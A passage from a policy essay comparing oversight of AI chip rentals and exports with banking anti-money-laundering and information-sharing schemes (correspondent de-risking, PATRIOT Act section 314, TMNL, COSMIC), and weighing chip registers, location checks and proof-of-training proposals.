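Some lenders keep lending but set conditions. Citi and JPMorgan added terms about US chip exports to a loan for Bridge, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). Manoj Purush, a lawyer in Singapore, told Reuters that lenders may require borrowers to show a licence before drawing money for chips. He also expects data centre operators to ask who will use the computing capacity and to require customers to report changes in ownership or use.

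This would give a landlord or a bank more information about indirect customers than it had about Megaspeed's customers, and no government would have to write the questions. Correspondent banks could have imposed similar terms on many of the respondents they dropped, but those accounts were too small to pay for the work, whereas a loan of several hundred million dollars can easily cover the legal fees.

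Even so, Purush's conditions could be hard on smaller neoclouds. He pointed out that an operator that loses a big customer may still have to pay for reserved electricity, construction and loan interest. An operator with one large tenant might not survive a six-month wait for a licence, even if Commerce eventually granted it.

Lenders have not left the region. Borrowers in Asia and the Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December 2026, 45% more than in 2025, according to Dealogic figures reported by AsiaOne. Nearly all of that was raised before the rule, so it is evidence of how attractive the business was but doesn't show how lenders will behave next year.

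### Who depends on rented chips

Most countries have no large AI data centres. The Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examined the leading cloud companies' sites in 2025 and found AI chips in only about 30 countries. Their survey did not cover private clusters or most neoclouds, so the true number is somewhat higher. Even so, a university group or start-up in most countries has to rent chips abroad, usually from an American or Chinese company.

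Much like a bank in the Pacific, these customers have no local alternative if the large providers decide that customers from their country are not worth checking. There is no sign in the reports so far that this has happened to a university or a small start-up because of the remote access rule. The rule itself should not affect them, since hardly any of them rent 760 H100s.

The sellers' stricter policy could change that. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a start-up in Jakarta rents ten H100s all year at $2 an hour. It pays about $175,000, of which the neocloud keeps $35,000. Tracing the start-up's investors costs the neocloud $10,000. If there is a 0.01% chance that one of them is a Chinese parent company, and being cut off from new chips would cost the neocloud $500 million, the risk adds an expected cost of $50,000 a year. The neocloud therefore loses $25,000 by keeping the start-up,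 just as the bank did.

Under the rule's own threshold, the neocloud would not need to worry about a customer renting ten chips. A ban on "any" Chinese use removes that protection, because a customer with ten chips can then do the neocloud as much damage as one with ten thousand. High demand for chips also makes it easier to refuse the customer, since the neocloud can rent the same ten to someone else whose ownership is obvious.

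Southeast Asian providers are more exposed than American ones when banks become cautious about lending. Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, estimates that companies in the region own only 16% of the data centre capacity they use, compared with 48% in the United States. The other 84% is in buildings owned by others, who rely mainly on bank loans. Large American cloud companies can pay for much of what they build from their own revenue, and they don't need the new country licence because they are buyers with a US headquarters.

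The rule therefore favours the largest American clouds over a local neocloud like Zankore, even if both have the same customers and equally good controls. Garcia Herrero wonders whether the American companies will take over space that Chinese tenants leave. (Natixis is one of Zankore's lenders, so her employer has money at stake.)

It is uncertain how many lawful customers the shipping restrictions affect. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a Chinese owner or tenant. If every tenant she could not identify were Chinese, the share would be 63% of total capacity. Even on that extreme assumption, more than a third of the capacity has no known connection with China, but its operators now also need licences for new chips unless they have a US headquarters. Her figures cover data centres of all kinds, many of which have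 few AI chips.

### The case for the rule

The rule's defenders can reply that chips have been reaching China on a large scale despite narrower measures. In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, enough electricity for roughly 1.4 million H100s.

Part of their evidence comes from public trade statistics. The server imports that China records from Taiwan are worth 75 times the server exports that Taiwan records to China. They attribute some of this gap to bookkeeping, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it first went. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia would appear in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, but not in Taiwan's figures as an export to China.

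Ordinary servers, which China can buy freely, also fall into this trade category. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for an ordinary machine. Nanos and colleagues conclude that many must have contained AI chips, worth at least $11 billion in 2026. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for such a high average, although it cannot prove that any particular shipment was illegal.

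This is a good argument for requiring licences for whole countries. A seller who checks a buyer in Malaysia may find nothing wrong, as Nvidia did on its early visits to Megaspeed's data centres. Checking buyers one at a time offers no protection if they can then send the servers on. Dropping a whole group of customers, or slowing sales to it, looks more reasonable when much of what is sent to that group disappears.

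Computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad makes up about 23% of China's total in 2026, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited by Garcia Herrero, and could reach 32% in 2027. About two thirds of the demand for it is in Southeast Asia, the region the rule affects most. That puts roughly 15% of China's computing power there, so losses in the region are largely intended.

Defenders can add that a licence requirement is not a refusal, and that closing such a gap is worth two weeks of confusion. This is fair if Commerce decides quickly. If it takes until summer, the delay will hurt a lawful operator with loans to repay almost as much as a ban would. Banks in the Caribbean likewise lost correspondent services without ever facing a ban.

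### Where the dropped customers may go

Payments that lost one route usually moved to another that the authorities could see less well. The equivalent for compute would be a developer that moves to a smaller provider, hides behind a reseller, or buys used machines. There is a first sign of growth in the used market. CNBC found that more people were offering Nvidia chips for resale after the announcement, according to AIAIAI.FYI. SemiAnalysis says some of the sellers are data centre operators that had signed Chinese tenants. Nvidia keeps records of who buys new servers from its partners, but it may have none of who buys those servers second-hand.

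A provider that refuses all Chinese customers makes it harder to split a training run among several providers, but only for a developer that discloses where it is from. The ban shuts out honest Chinese start-ups and does not stop a developer that uses a front company.

Chinese developers may also move their training back to China. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects they could do this and run the finished models on rented chips abroad. For now, this would slow them down. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading Chinese chips each perform 55% to 75% below the H100, so a laboratory would need two to four Chinese chips to replace one H100, and Chinese factories can't make enough.

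That is a success if the oversight was meant to keep China behind in AI, because the training run is slower and uses worse chips. But if the aim is to know when somebody is training a dangerous model, the United States has lost some of its ability to find out. An American provider can count the chips in Johor, watch the traffic between them and, if it has the right contract, ask who is using them, but it can do none of this for a data centre in Inner Mongolia full of Huawei chips.

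## Sharing information between providers

The developer in the earlier example who rents 700 H100s from each of five companies escapes notice because no company sees the other four leases. Banks have the same problem. *Project Hertha* (2025), a report on an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England, describes criminals who avoid detection by using many accounts at several institutions.

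Banks have found it fairly easy to share facts about who a customer is, but much harder to share what the customer does with its money.

### One file instead of ten

A respondent bank with ten correspondents used to send its licence, ownership papers and anti-money-laundering policies to all ten. Since December 2014, it has been able to upload them once to the KYC Registry run by Swift, the payment messaging network. Swift checks the file against the supporting documents, and the respondent decides which correspondents can open it.

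When Woodsome and Ramachandran reviewed services of this kind in 2018, most industry bodies were asking regulators how far a bank could rely on a shared file, and it was unclear who would be liable if the file was wrong. A correspondent that might be liable has good reason to repeat the checks, which removes much of the saving.

The registry holds what a respondent reports about itself, including its answers to the Wolfsberg questionnaire. It has no information about the importer, and JPMorgan's doubts about Danske's Estonian branch would not have appeared in it. But a respondent that uses one file for all its correspondents cannot easily give them different accounts of itself.

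The legal entity identifier solves the smaller problem of two banks knowing the same company by different names. It is a 20-character code for one company or other organisation. An issuer checks the company's details against sources such as business registers and publishes them in a free database. Issuers had assigned more than 1 million codes by 2018, according to Woodsome and Ramachandran. An entry should also name the parent company whose accounts include the company, although a company can decline to name its parent for reasons such as local secrecy law.

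If every lease of AI chips carried such a code, providers could recognise the same customer, and sometimes its sister companies, without exchanging files. The code would help more with a declared subsidiary such as Apex than with Megaspeed, because Megaspeed seems to have been connected to Alibaba through money and contracts, and the database does not record who finances a company.

Ownership registers are supposed to identify the people behind a company. FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) found that ownership information there was available, but that little of it was verified beyond the checks banks and other regulated firms make on their own customers. A chip seller that looked up Megaspeed there might have found a name with little assurance that it was the right one. Some foreign companies don't appear in Singapore's company register at all. *S'pore tough on financial crime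 but some improvements needed* (Sun, 2026) explains that, under a threshold more than 50 years old, a foreign company can keep a bank account in Singapore without registering.

Other governments have made their registers of company owners less useful to outsiders. In November 2022 the EU's highest court ended the public's general access to EU countries' registers because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the government.

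### Asking every bank at once

Section 314 of the PATRIOT Act created two channels for sharing information. Section 314(a) lets investigators find a suspect's accounts without knowing which banks to ask:

1. An investigator gives FinCEN the names of people or companies reasonably suspected of money laundering or terrorism.
2. FinCEN sends the names to banks and other financial institutions, normally every two weeks.
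3. Each institution searches its recent accounts and transactions, and has two weeks to report any match.
4. The investigator uses a subpoena or another legal process to get the details.

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects. The channel reached 13,887 institutions and produced 64,259 positive responses, about nine for each subject. These figures show that it can find accounts spread over many banks without any bank handing over its customer list. They don't show how many suspects were guilty, because a positive response means only that an institution found a match. The main limitation is that a search requires a name that is already known.

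Section 314(b) lets institutions share suspicions with one another. An institution that registers with FinCEN gets a "safe harbor", meaning customers cannot successfully sue it for sharing information within the rules. JPMorgan could in principle have used this channel to warn the New York bank that took on Danske's Estonian branch in 2013.

More than 7,200 institutions had registered by the 2025 financial year, up from more than 6,100 in FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. They filed at least 65,480 suspicious activity reports that mentioned the channel, about 1.4% of the 4.8 million filed that year. This understates the channel's use because some reports don't mention the sharing behind them, but most reports still seem to come from one institution working alone.

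Fear of lawsuits is part of the reason. In June 2026, FinCEN published guidance that the Section 314(b) safe harbor covers suspected fraud, and that institutions can share information by any means, including telephone. They can also discuss filing a joint report, according to Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026). But American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* points out that no court has tested whether the law covers fraud.

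The safe harbor also mostly ends at the US border, which is a serious weakness for correspondent banking. FinCEN's *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality* (2025) encourages American banks to share information with foreign banks, including their respondents. American banks can share payment records, owners' names and the IP addresses a customer used, but must not reveal whether they filed a suspicious activity report. The safe harbor doesn't cover this sharing, and the banks have to work out for themselves whether foreign privacy law allows it.

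### Every payment over €100

Five Dutch banks tried a more ambitious approach in July 2020, when they founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL). They hoped to find criminals who avoided detection by keeping money at different banks, a tactic the Dutch government described in a statement reported by Pinsent Masons. Suppose the importer split his $900,000 into nine equal payments and sent three through each of three banks. Each bank would see only $300,000, in payments that weren't very remarkable.

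Mondaq's *Joint Approach To Money Laundering By Dutch Banks Under Fire!* (2024) reports that the banks sent TMNL records of their customers' payments above €100 so that its software could look for patterns across all five banks. The Dutch central bank, DNB, supported the project because pooled data could reveal connections that no single bank could find.

In October 2022 the Dutch data protection authority called a bill to permit joint monitoring "a banking dragnet", as IAPP's *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause ‘unprecedented mass surveillance’* (2022) reports. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch bills, found that nobody had shown the monitoring to be necessary and proportionate. It also warned of exclusion and discrimination, in a passage quoted by the campaign group Privacy First.

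A new EU regulation then limited such sharing to high-risk customers, but TMNL's data covered all kinds of customers. The banks decided that their model was incompatible with the regulation and began closing TMNL down in July 2024, according to *Shock as Dutch banks’ AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O’Donoghue, 2024).

TMNL does not seem to have published figures on how much laundering it found, so its supporters had little evidence of benefit to weigh against the loss of privacy. The most optimistic figures for pooling data come from Project Aurora, a trial by BIS. Joint analysis detected up to three times as much complex laundering as banks working separately, with up to 80% fewer false alerts. An 80% cut would reduce the 111 false alerts for every real one in the earlier example to about 22. But the trial used synthetic payments, according to Finextra's *BIS explores use of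 data tech and collaboration to combat money laundering*. Real launderers would probably be harder to find, partly because they can change their methods.

The new EU rules, which apply from July 2027, leave some room for another attempt. The consultancy Projective Group says banks can form partnerships to share information if they assess the privacy risks and get their supervisor's approval. The Dutch data protection authority still wants evidence that wider sharing works, according to GRC Report's *Dutch Watchdog Urges Caution as AML Rules Expand Data Sharing Powers*. That evidence will be hard to produce without a trial on real payments.

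### Suspicion first

Singapore allowed banks to share information only after they had a reason for suspicion. Its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, launched a platform called COSMIC on 1 April 2024, backed by a 2023 law (*MAS Launches COSMIC Platform to Strengthen the Financial System’s Defence*, 2024). Six large banks take part. They can share information about a customer whose behaviour raises enough warning signs to cross a set threshold, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*. The platform began with three risks: misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, and payments for weapons of mass destruction.

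A bank can ask another bank about a customer, volunteer information if the signs are stronger, or put the customer on a watchlist that the others can see. In COSMIC's first year, according to FATF, the banks:

- filed 461 additional suspicious transaction reports, involving 1.6 billion Singapore dollars ($1.2 billion);
- closed 1,152 suspicious accounts;
- put another 91 customers under closer watch.

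Sun adds that the platform led to the detection of two suspicious networks. These are good results for six banks that were sharing voluntarily, but they only measure what the banks did. No one has published a count of how many of the 1,152 accounts belonged to criminals.

Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) reports that Singapore will extend its network to more banks and more kinds of risk over two years. According to Fintech News Singapore, the country intends to weigh the expansion against customers' confidentiality and the danger of undue de-risking.

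COSMIC intrudes on the privacy of far fewer people than TMNL did, but it can't help banks find a customer who looks ordinary at every one of them. The developer with 700 chips at each of five providers is that kind of customer, and finding it requires someone to add up its chips across providers before any of them is suspicious.

### Counting chips across providers

Researchers and legislators have proposed several compute counterparts to these schemes, and few of them are in use. They would close different gaps:

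| | Hidden users | Use split between providers | Hardware moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of large users | Only if resellers report too | Yes | No |
| Register of chips | No, it lists owners | No | Yes, if somebody inspects |
| Location checks | No | No | Yes |
| Proof of what a machine ran | No | Sometimes | No |

Under a system of large-user reports, each provider would tell one government office which large customers rented chips, how many they rented, and for how long. The office would then add up the leases of companies with the same owner. No American office appears to do this as of the end of 2026, and the Commerce Department never finalized the January 2024 proposal that came closest. The idea should be familiar to cloud companies, which, as Heim and colleagues point out, already have legal duties to report child sexual abuse material.

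The reporting threshold has to be well below the size of the training run the government is concerned about, so that splitting the run across unreported leases is very difficult. If providers reported every lease that could supply at least 10^25 FLOP at full speed, a developer planning a 10^26 FLOP run at 40% of full speed would need at least 25 unreported leases, from providers that did not know they had the same customer.

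Section 314(a) offers a model for a less burdensome version, in which the office sends the name of a suspected developer to every provider and asks for matches. In the Norwegian case, the American company would find no match, because its only customer is the Dublin firm. A correspondent bank could find the importer, whose name is in its payment messages. The office would therefore have to send the request to compute resellers as well, and they would need records good enough to answer it.

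### Keeping track of the hardware

A register of chips would work like a register of cars. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number and first buyer, and every later owner would report selling or moving it. No government is known to keep a complete register of AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current end user of each advanced chip that leaves the United States. The bill does not appear to have become law.

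A smuggler would not report a move, so the register needs inspections. An inspector does not have to find every chip:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)^number checked

If 5% of the 16,000 chips in Norway had disappeared, checking 50 randomly chosen serial numbers against a register would give a 92% chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors could have used such a register to check Megaspeed's inventory, and it would also cover second-hand sales. But the register would list the Dublin firm's landlord or the American company as the owner of the chips in Norway, and the Shenzhen developer would not appear in it.

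Location checks could reduce the need for visits. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, which gives a limit:

greatest possible distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that responds to a server in Oslo within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away, so it can't be in China. If the response takes 90 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 9,000 kilometres away, which is far enough to be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Norway on a congested network. The check can therefore prove that a chip is nearby but not that it has left. It also depends on a key that identifies the chip, because without one an ordinary computer in Oslo could respond for a chip somewhere else.

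The Chip Security Act would require a location check on exported chips within 180 days of becoming law. By December 2025, Nvidia had built software that can estimate which country a chip is in, but customers choose whether to install it. An honest operator might do so to reassure the Commerce Department or a lender, but a smuggler would not. If Commerce made the check a licence condition, inspectors would at least know to investigate any chip that stopped responding.

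Like the server audits that Nvidia requested, location checks would not reveal a remote user.

### Proving what a machine ran

Technical proof of a training run would let a developer show what its chips had been doing. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, set out a scheme in 2023 that works roughly as follows:

1. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training, together with a record of the data and settings.
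2. The chips occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if any of the weights change.
3. An inspector checks that the fingerprints match the developer's record.
4. The inspector picks a few intervals, repeats that part of the training, and compares the results.

Repeating a few intervals takes a small fraction of the original run's compute. The comparison has to allow for tiny differences, because chips can round numbers differently. Unless the repeat runs inside a protected system, the inspector also needs access to the weights and data, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. No large provider is known to offer such proof as a routine service, and an inspector could not yet trust the chips' own logs.

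The scheme could sometimes reveal that a developer had split training between providers. If a developer moved a training run from one provider to another, the last fingerprint at the old provider would match the first at the new one. The providers could discover this without seeing the model. But the developer could defeat a simple comparison by changing a single weight before the move.

### Secrets, surveillance and spies

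Large providers, like resellers, have commercial reasons to keep their customer lists to themselves. Google rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it, so Anthropic would not want every other provider to share Anthropic's bills with Google. Competition law also limits sharing, since rivals could use each other's customer lists to divide the market. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that American and British regulators were already examining the relationships between cloud companies and AI developers. They expected oversight to have a limited effect on competition because it would involve only the largest workloads.

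Providers could avoid most of this by reporting to a government office instead of to each other, and by leaving out prices. Replacing customers' names with fingerprints of their legal entity identifiers doesn't hide them by itself, because there are only a few million identifiers, and anybody could calculate the fingerprint of every one and look up the match. A technique called private set intersection is better, because it lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

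Lawful customers may also object to surveillance, as Dutch bank customers did, but a compute scheme can have a much higher threshold than TMNL's €100. The 10^25 FLOP threshold suggested earlier would affect only customers who spend millions of dollars. Most such customers are companies, and privacy law mainly protects people, although owners' names and staff login records would still count as personal data.

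The harder privacy problem is what the government does with the records later. FinCEN counts 464 agencies with access to its search tool for bank reports, and more than 63.9 million searches of the data in the 2025 financial year. The searches are evidence that investigators find the reports useful, but such wide access also lets many people look up a customer who has done nothing wrong. A law on compute reports could limit who may search them and require their deletion after a few years, though a later government could loosen those rules.

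A central list of who uses the world's AI chips, and where, would also attract spies. It could leak too, as bank reports did when a Treasury employee gave journalists thousands of pages of them, which became the "FinCEN Files" in 2020. Foreign buyers may also fear that location-checking software does more than measure distance. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors.

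The safest way to protect customer information is to collect less of it. Under a system like section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the government would ask providers to search their own records, so there would be no central list of customers to steal. But each request would reveal to every provider whom the government suspects, and one of them might warn the customer. Compute providers would need to be banned from tipping off customers, as banks are.

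### When everyone believes the same mistake

If one provider wrongly turns away an honest start-up, the start-up can try another. Shared warnings weaken that protection. Suppose that each of five providers makes this mistake with 5% of honest customers, and that their mistakes are independent. All five would reject the same customer about once in 3 million cases:

0.05^5 ≈ 0.0000003

If all five instead copied the warning from whichever provider the customer approached first, 5% of honest customers would find no provider willing to serve them. The true difference would be smaller because providers tend to make the same mistakes, since they dislike the same countries and company structures. It could still be very large, and banks' record of de-risking gives little reason to expect compute providers to make much effort for small customers.

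Banks in Singapore should not end a relationship solely because of information from COSMIC, even if the customer is on the watchlist, The Edge Singapore reports. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce. A bank that has read a warning can nearly always find another reason to close the account, and it may be afraid to be the only bank that keeps the customer.

Compute providers could protect customers from mistaken warnings better than banks do. Suspicious activity reports are secret, so a bank's customer may never learn what the problem was. Most compute warnings would concern something the customer could explain, such as an unclear owner or a declaration that did not match the network traffic. Unless there was a criminal investigation, a provider could tell the customer about the problem and correct the shared record if the explanation was good.

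### Does it help that there are so few large providers?

Singapore's COSMIC started with six banks, and 15 agreements would connect every pair of them. The 7,200 institutions registered under section 314(b) form almost 26 million pairs. Heim and colleagues list about ten companies with the largest cloud and computing operations, so sharing information between compute providers should be closer in practice to COSMIC. These companies have compliance staff, can agree on one format, and have few customers large enough to report.

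But the providers' interests conflict more than those of COSMIC's banks. Several of the large providers train frontier models themselves or partner closely with developers that do, so they may not want to report a partner or reveal what they are running. The list also includes ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which would be unlikely to join an American scheme and might break Chinese law if they did.

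A hidden customer can also avoid the biggest providers, just as a shell company can use a small bank outside COSMIC. The American company in the Norwegian case could join a sharing scheme with every other large cloud provider and still learn only the Dublin firm's name. Resellers would have to take part too, and governments or chip sellers would probably have to require it, because a firm that makes its money by keeping customers' identities private has no reason to volunteer.
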